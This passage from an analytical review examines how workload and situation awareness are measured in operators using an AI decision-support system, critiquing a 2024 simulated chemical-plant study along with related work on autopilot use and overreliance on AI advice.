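The supply term can have the opposite effect. Removing the brackets gives understanding + supply − demand, so people who give the task more attention get a higher score. For example, two operators might face the same two alarms and both rate understanding at 5 and demand at 6. One rates supply at 5 and scores 4. The other concentrates harder, rates supply at 7 and scores 6. The second operator will probably also report more effort on NASA-TLX. Across these two people, workload and "awareness" rise together, although both report the same understanding of the plant. In the ten-item version, supply also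 includes spare mental capacity, which hard work uses up, so the direction of the term's effect is hard to predict.

The simplest remedy is to report the three parts separately. Durso and colleagues did something similar by having controllers rate demand, supply, understanding and awareness on four separate lines. A rise in rated understanding as workload increases is more informative than a rise in the combined score, but the rating is still only the person's own opinion.

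### Do people know how aware they are?

Operators' ratings of their own situation awareness mostly have little to do with their results on awareness tests. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-ratings with two such tests, SAGAT and SPAM. Some of the studies found a moderate correlation between the tests and SART, a self-rating scale, but most found no significant one. Her explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. It seems plausible that an operator who has overlooked a falling pressure would rate their awareness highly, since people can't take into account what they haven't noticed.

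*Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study that looked at accuracy and confidence separately. People with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers about the situation, but their answers were less accurate. Other studies found that SART scores rose with NASA-TLX scores. SART's demand term should produce the opposite pattern, so something else must have outweighed it in those studies, perhaps the extra attention people gave to a hard task.

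Task results can also affect the ratings. People who do well may conclude that they understood what was going on, even if they succeeded by luck or by copying a good suggestion. If following advice improves performance, it could therefore raise self-rated awareness without improving understanding. Performance itself would be no better as a measure of awareness, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between the two.

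Self-ratings are still useful because they are easy to collect, they don't interrupt the work, and an operator's confidence affects whether they ask for help. But a high SART score is poor evidence that an operator would have answered factual questions about the plant correctly.

### Why workload might lower awareness, or raise it

Attention is limited, so an operator handling three alarms may have none left for checking a gauge. This *overload* explanation predicts that awareness falls as workload rises, at least once the work becomes heavy.

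But awareness also takes effort. An operator who compares trends, looks for the cause of a change and works out what will happen next is doing more work than one who waits for an alarm. On this view, the operator who is more aware of what the plant is doing may well have the higher workload.

A third possibility is that someone with almost nothing to do may get bored and stop paying attention, so that workload and awareness are both low. Giving that person a little more to do could raise both. But uneventful work can also feel demanding. In three of the experiments that Hughes and colleagues reanalysed, participants rated watching a gauge as the most demanding of the three tasks overall, and the most frustrating. An operator who has lost track of the plant during a dull shift might therefore report a fairly high workload.

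All three explanations can be true at once, because they apply to different levels of workload and to different comparisons. Here is an invented example with two operators, each of whom deals with one alarm and then with two:

| | Workload | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed operator, one alarm | 30 | 60% |
| Diligent operator, one alarm | 50 | 80% |
| Relaxed operator, two alarms | 60 | 45% |
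| Diligent operator, two alarms | 80 | 65% |

The second alarm raises each operator's workload by 30 points and lowers their awareness by 15 percentage points. But in each alarm row, the operator with the higher workload scores 20 points higher on awareness. Across all four results, the correlation is close to zero. So each person's awareness can fall as their workload rises, even when the people with higher workloads are the more aware ones.

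### The 2024 experiment with unmanned vehicles

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) write in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that there has been little research on how workload and situation awareness relate. Their participants operated unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task. The researchers measured workload with subjective ratings and a secondary task, and compared each measure with situation awareness. Overall, awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased, which fits the overload explanation.

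The participants differed more than the researchers had expected. Awareness correlated with only one of the two workload measures for half of them, and with neither for another 30%. At most about a fifth of the participants could therefore have shown the relationship that the average suggests on both measures.

Some of this variation may be noise, since a correlation within one person depends on a limited number of observations. Some people may also cope with a harder task by working harder, which would protect their awareness for a while. The two workload measures may also capture different things, since a person can feel overwhelmed and still respond promptly to a secondary task, or feel fine while missing half of it. Whatever the reason, the 20% average is a poor guide to any particular operator. The experiment also tested what happens as the workload changes, not whether people who choose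 to work harder end up knowing more.

### When both go up

Operators can therefore have a higher workload and better situation awareness at the same time. How to interpret such a result depends on how the researchers measured the two.

If awareness is measured with SAGAT and workload with NASA-TLX, a rise in both suggests that operators knew more and found the work more demanding. The researchers would still need to check which of the six NASA-TLX scales rose. Higher mental demand and effort would fit the idea that building awareness takes work, but higher frustration would not. If awareness is measured with SPAM, a rise in both is fairly persuasive when operators had to answer at once, because a heavy workload should have slowed their answers. It is less persuasive if they could delay answering or read the answers from an AI panel.

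With SART, the same result could come from people who concentrated harder, felt more confident or knew they had done well, but understood no more than the others. Abbas and colleagues report that people who closely followed an AI recommender had both a higher workload and better awareness. To interpret that finding, a reader needs to know which instruments measured workload and awareness.

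## Did operators who followed the AI more closely do better and work harder?

The claim that operators who followed the AI closely performed better, knew more about the plant and had a higher workload comes from comparisons between three pairs of participants, six people in all. The full experiment was larger, and it gives better evidence about the effects of having the AI system than about the effects of following it closely.

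The same team wrote several papers about the experiment. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version of their preprint and repeats its claim. It came out online in September 2024 and in a 2025 issue. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the recommender worked and reports statistical tests. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the training and the questions participants answered. The papers draw on the same participants, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

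### The plant and the participants

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. Participants used three screens. One showed the whole plant, another showed the section they had opened, and the third was a support panel with the alarm list and procedures. The plant had 80 alarms, including some nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem.

In the full experiment, 92 volunteers worked in four groups. Two groups had their procedures on paper, a third had them on screen, and the fourth had them on screen with the AI system's suggestion box. The AI comparison uses only the third and fourth groups, which is a good design choice because their displays differed only in the suggestion box.

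Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants in these two groups, but their group sizes, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48, which is the number Mietkiewicz and colleagues report. This discrepancy hardly matters, but some analyses covered far fewer people. The comparison of reaction times used 21 from each group, and the smartwatch comparison used 14 and 17.

Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. On a scale from 1 to 5, both groups rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 on average and their familiarity with control rooms at 2. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. They then dealt with three emergencies of 15 to 18 minutes each, always in this order:

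1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime so that the pressure drops less quickly.
3. A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section. Adjusting the cooling water in the absorber doesn't help, so the participant calls the supervisor, who sends someone out to the equipment. Until the repair is done, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms come in.

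Participants answered questions about the situation during each emergency and filled in NASA-TLX and SART afterwards.

### How the system produced a suggestion

The system had two parts. The first was an *influence diagram*, a network that links quantities such as nitrogen flow and tank pressure by probabilities. It also includes the operator's options and the costs of possible accidents. The team built it mainly from the physical equations of the process. The second was a set of *reinforcement-learning agents*, programs that had learned to control the plant by trial and error.

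The diagram first looks for readings that don't fit together. For readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ)]

The top of the fraction is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they occur together according to the model. A positive logarithm signals a conflict. In an invented example, the automatic control is on 90% of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, and the two coincide 1% of the time. The fraction is then (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.01 = 9, and its logarithm is positive, so the system looks for a fault that would explain the combination, such as a failed control valve.

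Next, it compares the operator's options. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

where h runs over the possible outcomes and U is the value of each (negative for a loss). The model puts the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If doing nothing carried a 5% risk of that loss and setting the flow by hand carried a 0.1% risk, the expected losses would be $50,000 and $1,000, and the system would recommend setting the flow. It looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps.

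The diagram works with ranges, so it can only recommend an interval. In the first emergency that interval was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent trained for this kind of fault then proposed an exact value of 5.6, which the box showed because it lay within the interval.

This check protects against extreme values from the agent, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, but not against a wrong diagnosis from the diagram, which would make the interval wrong too.

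The agents' training also matters for interpreting adherence. An agent's reward was the negative of the total distance between the plant's readings and their targets:

reward = −Σ |reading − target|

An agent therefore learned to bring the plant back to normal as quickly as possible. This reward did not depend on whether a person could keep up with the agent's suggestions.

### What having the system did

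People with the AI system acted sooner. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured a reaction time, which ran until the participant took the first step in the procedure (for example, switching the nitrogen valve to manual), and a response time, which ran until the corrective action itself (for example, setting the valve to the right value). These are the group averages, apparently in seconds:

| Emergency | Reaction, no AI | Reaction, AI | Response, no AI | Response, AI |
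|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The difference in reaction time was statistically significant in the first two emergencies, while the difference in response time was significant only in the second. Neither was significant in the third. Participants varied a great deal. In the second emergency, for example, the AI group's response times averaged 155, with a standard deviation of 169.

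Some of the time saved may have come from early warning. The suggestion box could show the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm went off, so participants with the box could start responding sooner, regardless of how good the suggested values were.

Abbas and colleagues also report that the AI group recovered the plant faster, saw fewer alarms and acted more accurately, meaning closer to a fixed expert value in the procedure manual. But the consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

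In the results section of their preprint, Abbas and colleagues report that the group without AI performed better overall, but in the discussion they report that the group with AI did. In the journal version, they report in both sections that the AI group performed better. The journal version is easier to believe, because the overall score depends on recovery time and the AI group recovered faster. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found better overall performance with AI in the first two emergencies, and no difference in the third.

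The evidence for a lower workload is weaker than the summaries suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found a lower average NASA-TLX score in the AI group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect). Of the six scales, only frustration differed significantly, with p = 0.04 on one test and 0.02 on another. They ran seven comparisons, counting the overall score, and a strict correction for that number would require p below about 0.007. It seems likely enough that the system made the work less frustrating, but there is little sign that it made the work less demanding in other ways.

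The AI group scored clearly lower on the awareness questions asked during the emergencies, but none of the ten SART items differed significantly between the groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with AI relied on the system too much and learned less about the situation than those who worked through the ordinary procedures.

In the journal version, Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness with AI in the results and discussion, but in the abstract and conclusion they say it increased. Their measurements support the finding of lower awareness.

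Even the lower score needs caution, because the two groups may not have taken the same test. The team called its method SPAM, but scored what participants answered instead of how fast they answered. According to Amazu and colleagues, researchers usually asked one question each at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The questions covered which alarm to check first, why an alarm had gone off and what would change after the participant's action. The AI group's list also has questions about the system itself, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Amazu and colleagues don't make clear whether these replaced the first two questions or were added to them. The researchers who rated the answers were also present during the sessions, so they presumably knew who had the AI system, which could have influenced their ratings.

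### Three pairs of participants

To examine differences within the AI group, Abbas and colleagues selected six people by their preferred source of information. They identified these preferences from eye-tracking maps and other data, including how far each person's settings were from the suggested ones. Three of the six, P24, P32 and P96, used both the AI's short procedure and its exact control values. The researchers compared each of them with someone who had a different preference. P21 used the AI procedure but paid little attention to the exact values, P30 used the ordinary on-screen procedures, and P37 combined those with the AI procedure.

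The person who used the exact values was the closer follower in each pair, although P96 and P37 were fairly similar. This is how the closer followers compared with their partners:

| Closer follower and partner | Performance | Awareness | General workload | Rating of the AI as additional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P24 compared with P21 | Worse | Higher | Higher | Not reported |
| P32 compared with P30 | Better | Higher | Lower | Higher |
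| P96 compared with P37 | Better | Higher | Lower | Higher |

Only awareness fits the claim in all three pairs. P24 followed the suggestions more closely than P21 in the main emergency, but recovered more slowly, was less accurate and had more serious consequences. Both followed the suggestions poorly when the alarms piled up. P24 was the only closer follower with the higher general workload in the pair. Abbas and colleagues describe P30 as having a higher workload than P32, and P37 as having a higher task load than P96.

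They apparently based their conclusion that close followers had a higher workload on the last column. After all three emergencies, participants rated how much additional work the AI suggestions had caused, and P32 and P96 gave higher ratings than their partners. But this question covers the load from one source, while NASA-TLX covers the load of the whole task. P30 mostly ignored the suggestions and so had little reason to find them laborious. An operator can find it a nuisance to keep up with a suggestion box and still have an easier shift than a colleague who is searching through the full procedures.

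The ratings across the whole AI group also cast doubt on whether this question measures overload. People who rated the AI as more of an additional load reacted faster, had fewer alarms and, according to their skin conductance, sweated less. Abbas and colleagues call this pattern surprising and recommend investigating it further.

Three pairs would be very little evidence even if they all agreed. If following the AI closely had nothing to do with awareness, the closer follower would still have higher awareness in all three pairs one time in eight. The researchers also don't explain why they chose these six people out of 25, and different pairs might have shown a different pattern.

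The six also differed in experience before they started:

| Participant | Preferred source | Industry familiarity (1–5) | Control-room familiarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P21 | AI procedure | 1 | 3 |
| P24 | AI procedure and exact values | 3 | 2 |
| P30 | Ordinary procedures | 4 | 2 |
| P32 | AI procedure and exact values | 3 | 2 |
| P37 | AI and ordinary procedures | 3 | 3 |
| P96 | AI procedure and exact values | 3 | 2 |

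The three closer followers gave identical ratings, and each of their partners differed from them on at least one scale. Abbas and colleagues observed that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer the ordinary procedures, while those who knew it least preferred the AI's suggestions. Differences between followers and non-followers may therefore be partly due to how well they knew the industry.

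Participant P30 didn't follow the AI and failed the task, but reported more trust in the AI than P32 did. The researchers suspect that P30 realised afterwards that following the suggestions would have worked better. If so, trust ratings collected at the end of an experiment partly reflect the outcome and are a poor guide to how much people relied on the system during the task.

It is also unclear which awareness score the pair comparisons refer to, since there were two. If it was SART, there is a further problem with the formula. Amazu and colleagues give the standard formula for this experiment, but Abbas and colleagues print

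SART understanding = SART demand − SART supply

Suppose a participant's item ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply. The standard score is 15 − (9 − 20) = 26, while the printed formula gives 9 − 20 = −11. If the demand total rises to 15, the standard score falls to 20, but the score from the printed formula rises to −5. A high score on the printed formula would mean a demanding situation or little attention to spare, which is closer to workload than to awareness. "Higher workload and better awareness" could then be almost the same finding. The formula is probably a misprint, with an equals sign where a minus sign and brackets should be, but it appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

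### Correlations across the AI group

Abbas and colleagues also had a deviation score for everyone in the AI group, with a low score meaning close following. They calculated how this score correlated with their other measures and reported the correlations stronger than 0.4 in either direction. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

People who deviated more took longer to react and to recover the plant. They were less accurate, scored lower on the awareness questions asked during the task, pressed the acknowledge button less often and rated the AI as less helpful. This supports two parts of the claim, that closer followers performed better and that they had better awareness scores. It is better evidence than the pairs because it uses the whole group.

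Abbas and colleagues report almost no evidence that operators who followed the AI more closely worked harder. They mention no correlation above 0.4 between deviation from the AI's suggestions and NASA-TLX, the separate task-load rating or the rating of the AI as additional work. The strongest evidence is that closer followers had wider pupils, which is an ambiguous sign of mental effort.

Some of their other results suggest the opposite, that closer followers had a lower workload. They observe in the discussion that people who felt better supported generally had a lower task load, and closer followers did feel better supported by the AI. Slower recovery also went with both higher task load and larger deviations. But correlations of this size are too weak to show indirectly that close followers had a lower workload. If A and B correlate at 0.5 and B and C do too, the correlation between A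 and C can still be anything from −0.5 to 1. Supporting the claim would require the direct correlation between deviation and workload, which the text doesn't give.

#### How certain are these correlations?

With 25 participants, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be negligible or quite strong. The team's chart of average deviations covers only 23 people, and with that number the interval would barely include zero.

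The number of correlations makes this worse. If researchers took 26 unrelated measures from 25 people, about 16 of the 325 possible pairs would correlate more strongly than 0.4 by chance. Some of the reported relationships are therefore likely to be due to chance, and we can't tell which ones from the list.

In the journal version, Abbas and colleagues try to deal with this through a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Their corrected threshold is 0.0019, which corresponds to about 26 tests. With 25 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.59 or stronger to pass it. These are the relationships that they name as having survived:

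- better overall performance with faster recovery, fewer alarms and milder consequences;
- higher task load with slower recovery;
- larger deviations from the AI with slower recovery and slower reactions;
- slower reactions with less trust in the AI, lower ratings of its helpfulness and less importance given to its exact values.

The text reports no correlation between adherence and either awareness or workload that survived the correction. Of the three parts of the claim, only better performance survived, in the form of speed.

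The correction itself is doubtful, though. The researchers took their p-values from a two-sample t-test, which tests whether two averages differ, not whether two measures are correlated. If they used it to compare the two groups, it couldn't have tested deviation from the AI's suggestions, because only one group received suggestions. The 26 tests also seem too few to cover every pair of so many measures in the matrix. This analysis therefore doesn't show which correlations would pass a proper test.

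#### Built-in relationships

The surviving link between deviation and speed may partly result from how deviation is calculated. If the deviation score averages the difference over time, starting late raises the score by itself. Suppose the suggested flow is 5.6 for ten minutes and the actual flow is zero until the participant acts. Someone who enters exactly 5.6 after one minute has an average deviation of 0.56, while someone who does so after four minutes has an average of 2.24. Both accepted the advice completely, but the slower one appears to have followed it much less closely.

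The link with accuracy has a similar problem. Accuracy measures how close an operator came to an expert's value, and adherence measures how close they came to the AI's, so when the expert's and the AI's values are similar, the two scores will be too.

The awareness questions may also have favoured close followers. Participants with AI were asked what the suggestion was about and what action it recommended, which would have been easy for people who were carrying it out. Someone who understood the plant well but was working from the ordinary procedures might have scored lower. The correlation between following and awareness could therefore mean only that people who used the suggestions knew what the suggestions were.

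### Was the suggested value the right one?

Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's value as optimal partly because the agents brought the plant back to normal in simulations where the agents' values went straight to the controls. They also mention a correlation between larger deviations and worse consequences, but their detailed list of correlations for the deviation score includes slower recovery and poorer recovery status, not consequences.

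The advice may not always have been the best available. In the second emergency, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe it, the diagram first gives the control valve as the cause. It identifies the failed nitrogen supply only after a second check, ten seconds later, shows that the problem persists. In the third, the first recommendation is to adjust the cooling water in the absorber, which doesn't work. A good human expert might well have taken the same steps. But a participant who hesitated for ten seconds in the second emergency, or who called the supervisor early in the third, would have deviated from the advice without making a mistake.

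P21 and P24 are also a small counterexample, since P24 stayed closer to the AI's values but had the worse outcome. One person's bad result can have many causes, but it is at least a reason not to equate closeness to the AI with good performance.

A setting that is optimal for a program may not be optimal for a person, either. An agent controlling the plant directly can change the setting at every step, but a participant has to notice the blinking box, read the number and enter it, and by then the plant's state has changed. If the right setting goes up and down, someone who copies it with a delay may be raising the value when it should be falling. A steady setting in the middle could then work better than trying to follow every change. Abbas and colleagues write that future versions should take human delay into account.

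### When the alarms piled up

Delay mattered most in the third emergency. The agent's suggestions rose and fell in a wave to keep the reactor's temperature down, so following them required constant, abrupt changes while the participant also dealt with other alarms.

In this emergency, the AI group's accuracy fell and its NASA-TLX score rose. Abbas and colleagues also looked at four participants individually (P21, P24, P32 and P37). In the overload phase, all four deviated more from the suggestions, had a higher task load, opened more of the ordinary procedures and took longer to act. The advantage of having the AI system also became hard to detect, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in reaction time, response time or overall performance in this emergency.

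When the same operators faced a harder situation, their workload went up and they followed the AI less closely. The claim about close followers is that they had a higher workload than operators who followed the AI less. These can both be true because the first compares situations and the second compares people. But the claim doesn't mean that operators follow the AI more closely when they are busier.

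The overload result also has weaknesses. The third emergency always came last, so participants may have been tired or more practised. They also had to control a cooling temperature instead of a nitrogen flow, so the raw deviations aren't comparable. Abbas and colleagues generally rescaled their measures to run from 0 to 1 within each emergency, but such scores show only where a participant stood relative to the others, not whether people in general deviated more in one emergency than in another. They don't explain how they dealt with this when they compared the two emergencies.

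The rest of the analysis has a related drawback because it averages each participant's results from the three emergencies into one number per measure. A participant who followed the advice closely in the first two emergencies and gave up on it in the third could get the same score as one who followed it moderately throughout.

When operators can't keep up with the suggestions, Abbas and colleagues see two options. The system could take over the control actions, or the operators could handle the problem manually without trying to match the suggested values precisely. For the first option, they propose that when a second model predicts the operator is about to fail, the system should ask the operator for confirmation before taking over. This model uses only data available during the emergency, such as plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions on the screens. They report that it predicted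 failures in the third emergency with 95.8% accuracy. However, they identified the model's "failure" state by checking which state appeared in the records of participants who had failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would work with new people. They have not yet examined how the predicted failures relate to workload and awareness.

### What the team concedes, and what others can check

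Abbas and colleagues describe their participants as relatively few and not expert, and call for a larger, more varied group that includes working operators. They also note that they studied only one simulated plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues add that they did not adjust the smartwatch data for differences between individuals, which matters because resting heart rates vary a lot.

The team's public repositories contain the questionnaire answers, the logs of the plant and the participants' actions, and a separate file with the processed results. Anyone could use these data to calculate the missing correlation between deviation and NASA-TLX across all the participants with AI, and to check whether it depends on one or two people. They could also work out which SART formula the team used, and recalculate each person's deviation from their first action onwards, so that slow starters no longer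 count as poor followers. The team has also released the models behind the recommender but not the plant simulator, so the experiment is easier to reanalyse than to repeat.

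## Why might close followers work harder and understand more?

The control-room experiment gave little direct evidence that close followers had a higher workload. Following advice might still take effort and teach an operator something about the plant, but close followers could also work harder and understand more even if following caused neither. These explanations lead to different predictions, so a suitable experiment could distinguish them.

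### How following could take effort

An operator with a suggestion box has one more thing to watch. In the control-room experiment, the "acknowledge" box blinked whenever the suggestion changed. The blinking helps operators notice new advice but also interrupts what they are doing.

Keeping up with the changes takes time too. If the suggested value changes every 30 seconds and takes 10 seconds to read and enter, an operator who enters every new value spends a third of the time on this task. An operator who chooses a value in the middle and leaves it there spends 10 seconds in total.

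The operator also has to turn the advice into control actions, which means opening the right part of the plant on the screen, switching a controller to manual and typing a number. The operator would have to do most of this without advice too, so only the extra adjustments count as work added by following it.

Some operators check the advice before they act on it. Abbas and colleagues report that participants who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions opened more displays of plant sections and held their gaze longer on what they looked at. This fits the idea that checking takes work, although long looks are an ambiguous sign of effort.

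Finally, operators have to reconcile the advice with their own judgement. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that people with an adviser must also decide whether to consult, follow or disregard it. They cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found dealing with AI recommendations so burdensome that they stopped using them in their final judgements.

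Operators who don't follow the suggestions closely also do some of this extra work. Anyone who consults the box has to watch it, and checking a suggestion takes as much work whether the operator then accepts or rejects it. Reconciling is probably hardest for operators who disagree with the advice, who are also the most likely to override it. Only the work of tracking and entering new values clearly increases with adherence. Following suggestions can also save work, such as searching the full procedures for the right step, so close followers could have a higher or lower workload than other operators.

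### How following could improve awareness

A suggestion that names the cause of a problem can help an operator understand it. If the suggestion shows that the nitrogen supply has failed, the operator doesn't have to work this out from a falling pressure and a list of alarms. The suggested action also shows which variable matters. For example, a novice who sees a recommended nitrogen flow learns that the flow affects the pressure. An operator who enters the value can then watch the pressure respond, which may make it easier to anticipate what will happen next.

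Much of this benefit, though, comes from reading the suggestion rather than following it. Someone who reads the cause and then sets a different flow knows the cause just as well. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI's suggestions easier to understand scored higher on the awareness questions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that understanding the advice may matter more than copying the number.

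Following good advice early could also prevent further alarms, leaving the operator more attention for the plant. The operator has to act on the advice to get this benefit. But in the same experiment, participants who had more alarms scored higher on the awareness questions, contrary to what one would expect, and also had higher NASA-TLX workload scores. The researchers calculated these correlations across both groups, and the group without AI had more alarms and better awareness scores, so the link between alarms and awareness may just reflect the difference between the groups. Even if preventing alarms does improve awareness, it should reduce workload, so it can't explain why workload and awareness would rise together.

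Close followers might work harder and understand more most plausibly because they check the AI's suggestions. An operator might open the tank display, compare the pressure trend with the stated cause and work out whether the suggested flow makes sense. This takes effort and teaches the operator about the plant. If the advice is right, the operator will usually then follow it. Operators who check would therefore have higher adherence, workload and awareness, but the added workload and awareness would come from checking the advice rather than following it.

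### When is advice worth the effort?

People sometimes leave a working aid unused. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, explained why this can be rational. The technical report became a journal article in 1993.

In the experiment that prompted this question, one-person crews flew a simulated scout helicopter on 30-minute missions and commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. If they stopped steering to type, the scout coasted to a stop unless the autopilot was on. The autopilot reached only 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel, so the experimenters expected crews to switch it on before typing and fly by hand the rest of the time.

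None of the five crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both, but were no more likely to use the autopilot when they were typing.

Switching on the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some instructions were also urgent, and delaying them made the crew more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

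Kirlik modelled the choice as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which each action affects the next situation and its reward. The autopilot earned 1 point per second. Flying by hand earned more or less, depending on the pilot's skill, but nothing while the pilot was typing. Typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and switching the autopilot off took 1 second.

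A simplified version of the comparison fits on one line. A pilot who otherwise flies by hand should switch on the autopilot for a typing session if

typing time × 1 > (time to switch on + time to switch off) × R + time to switch on × P

The left side is what the autopilot earns while the pilot types. R is the average amount the pilot earns per second by flying by hand throughout, and P is the penalty per second of delay in typing.

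For example, a good pilot who earns 1.4 points per second by hand and flies for 40 of every 50 seconds has an R of 1.4 × 40/50 = 1.12. If switching on takes 1 second and delay carries no penalty, the pilot gains 10 points and loses 2 × 1.12 = 2.24. If it takes 8 seconds, roughly the real figure, the loss is 9 × 1.12 = 10.08, slightly more than the gain. A delay penalty of 5 points per second would raise the loss to about 50.

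The full model gave similar results. When the autopilot took 1 second to switch on and there was no penalty, this pilot's best strategy was to use it only for typing, which earned 1.3 points per second. When it took more than 7 seconds, the best strategy was to fly by hand throughout, which earned 1.1. With a penalty of 5, using the autopilot only for typing was the best strategy only when switching it on took a second or less.

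Kirlik concluded that many of the crews may have been acting appropriately. But there were only five crews, and nobody could measure the penalty for delay precisely. The model also describes what well-adapted people would do and doesn't show how these crews made their decisions.

#### Reading and checking

A recommender that is always on doesn't need engaging, but its advice still takes effort to read and check. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, predict that people's use of an aid depends partly on the difference between its reliability and that of manual operation. The effort belongs in the same comparison. Using advice is worthwhile if

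(accuracy with advice − accuracy alone) × cost of a mistake > effort with advice − effort alone

In this invented example, a mistake costs 100 points and effort is measured in the same points:

| Strategy | Correct decisions | Effort | Average loss from mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 70% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Follow without checking | 80% | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Read and check, then decide | 90% | 8 | 10 | 18 |

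Checking is the best strategy here because it prevents an average loss of 10 points and takes only 6 points of extra effort. If worse displays raised that effort to 11 points, following without checking would be better. The same would be true if a mistake lost only 50 points, because checking would then prevent an average loss of only 5.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that accepting wrong advice is partly a strategic choice, whereas other researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. They ran five experiments with 731 people in total, recruited online.

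Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by tracing the path instead of solving the maze.

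Participants who saw only the suggested exit accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they saw a highlighted path, but the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was easier to check (a highlighted line instead of a list such as "left, up, right") and when correct answers earned more money.

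The maze study is better evidence for the cost-benefit account than the helicopter study because the researchers varied the costs and benefits themselves. But they also predicted that the highlighted path would help in the medium mazes, and it didn't. Perhaps the path didn't save enough effort there, but an account that allows such explanations after the fact is hard to refute. The mazes are also very different from a chemical plant, where a problem can get worse while the operator is checking.

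On this account, people who check suggestions should work harder than people who follow them blindly. It doesn't follow that close followers will generally work harder. In the example above, the person who follows every suggestion without checking has perfect adherence and does the least work. If the advice is always right, a measure of adherence can't distinguish the two groups.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

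Operators may follow the suggestions closely because they already understand the situation. An operator who knows that the nitrogen has stopped can recognise a sensible suggestion, or choose much the same value without it. This would explain why close followers understand more, but not why they work harder.

Diligence could explain both the harder work and the better understanding. A conscientious participant may read every display, answer the awareness questions carefully, follow instructions and find the session tiring. Experience is a less convincing explanation because it should improve awareness but usually make the work easier.

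The measures may also overlap, for example if the awareness questions ask about the suggestion itself or the awareness score includes ratings of demand.

It is also possible that workload affects how closely people follow. Setting that aside, each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Following causes effort and awareness | If researchers get people to follow more closely without making them check more, workload and awareness both rise |
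| Checking causes effort and awareness | If advice becomes harder to check and people check less, awareness falls even if they follow just as closely |
| Awareness causes following | People who learn the cause of a fault beforehand follow more right advice and less wrong advice |
| Diligence causes all three | Close followers also work harder and know more in episodes without advice, and changes in one person's adherence have no effect on that person's workload or awareness |
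| The measures overlap | The link disappears when awareness questions concern only the plant and workload is measured separately |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, diligent people may check more, and checking may then improve their awareness.

### Experiments that could separate them

#### Show or hide the advice at random

A computer could decide at random whether the suggestion box appears in each episode. Comparing episodes with and without it would show the effect of having advice, but not of following it closely.

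The recommender can keep calculating suggestions in the background during the hidden episodes, so researchers can also measure how close each participant comes to a suggested value they never saw. A participant who is 3 units away from that value whether it is visible or hidden probably isn't following it at all.

Researchers could also show operators only the cause ("nitrogen supply failed") in some episodes, only the suggested flow in others, and both or neither in the rest. If naming the cause improves awareness and showing the suggested flow adds nothing, copying that flow probably does not help operators understand the plant.

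#### Include wrong advice

When advice is right, people may end up near the suggested value whether they followed it blindly, checked it carefully or already understood the problem. Only the blind followers should stay near that value when the advice is wrong.

If the participants with the highest workload and awareness follow correct advice closely but override wrong advice, their awareness probably doesn't come from following advice. To find out whether it comes from checking the advice, researchers would need to know which displays these participants opened after the advice appeared and whether they already knew the answer.

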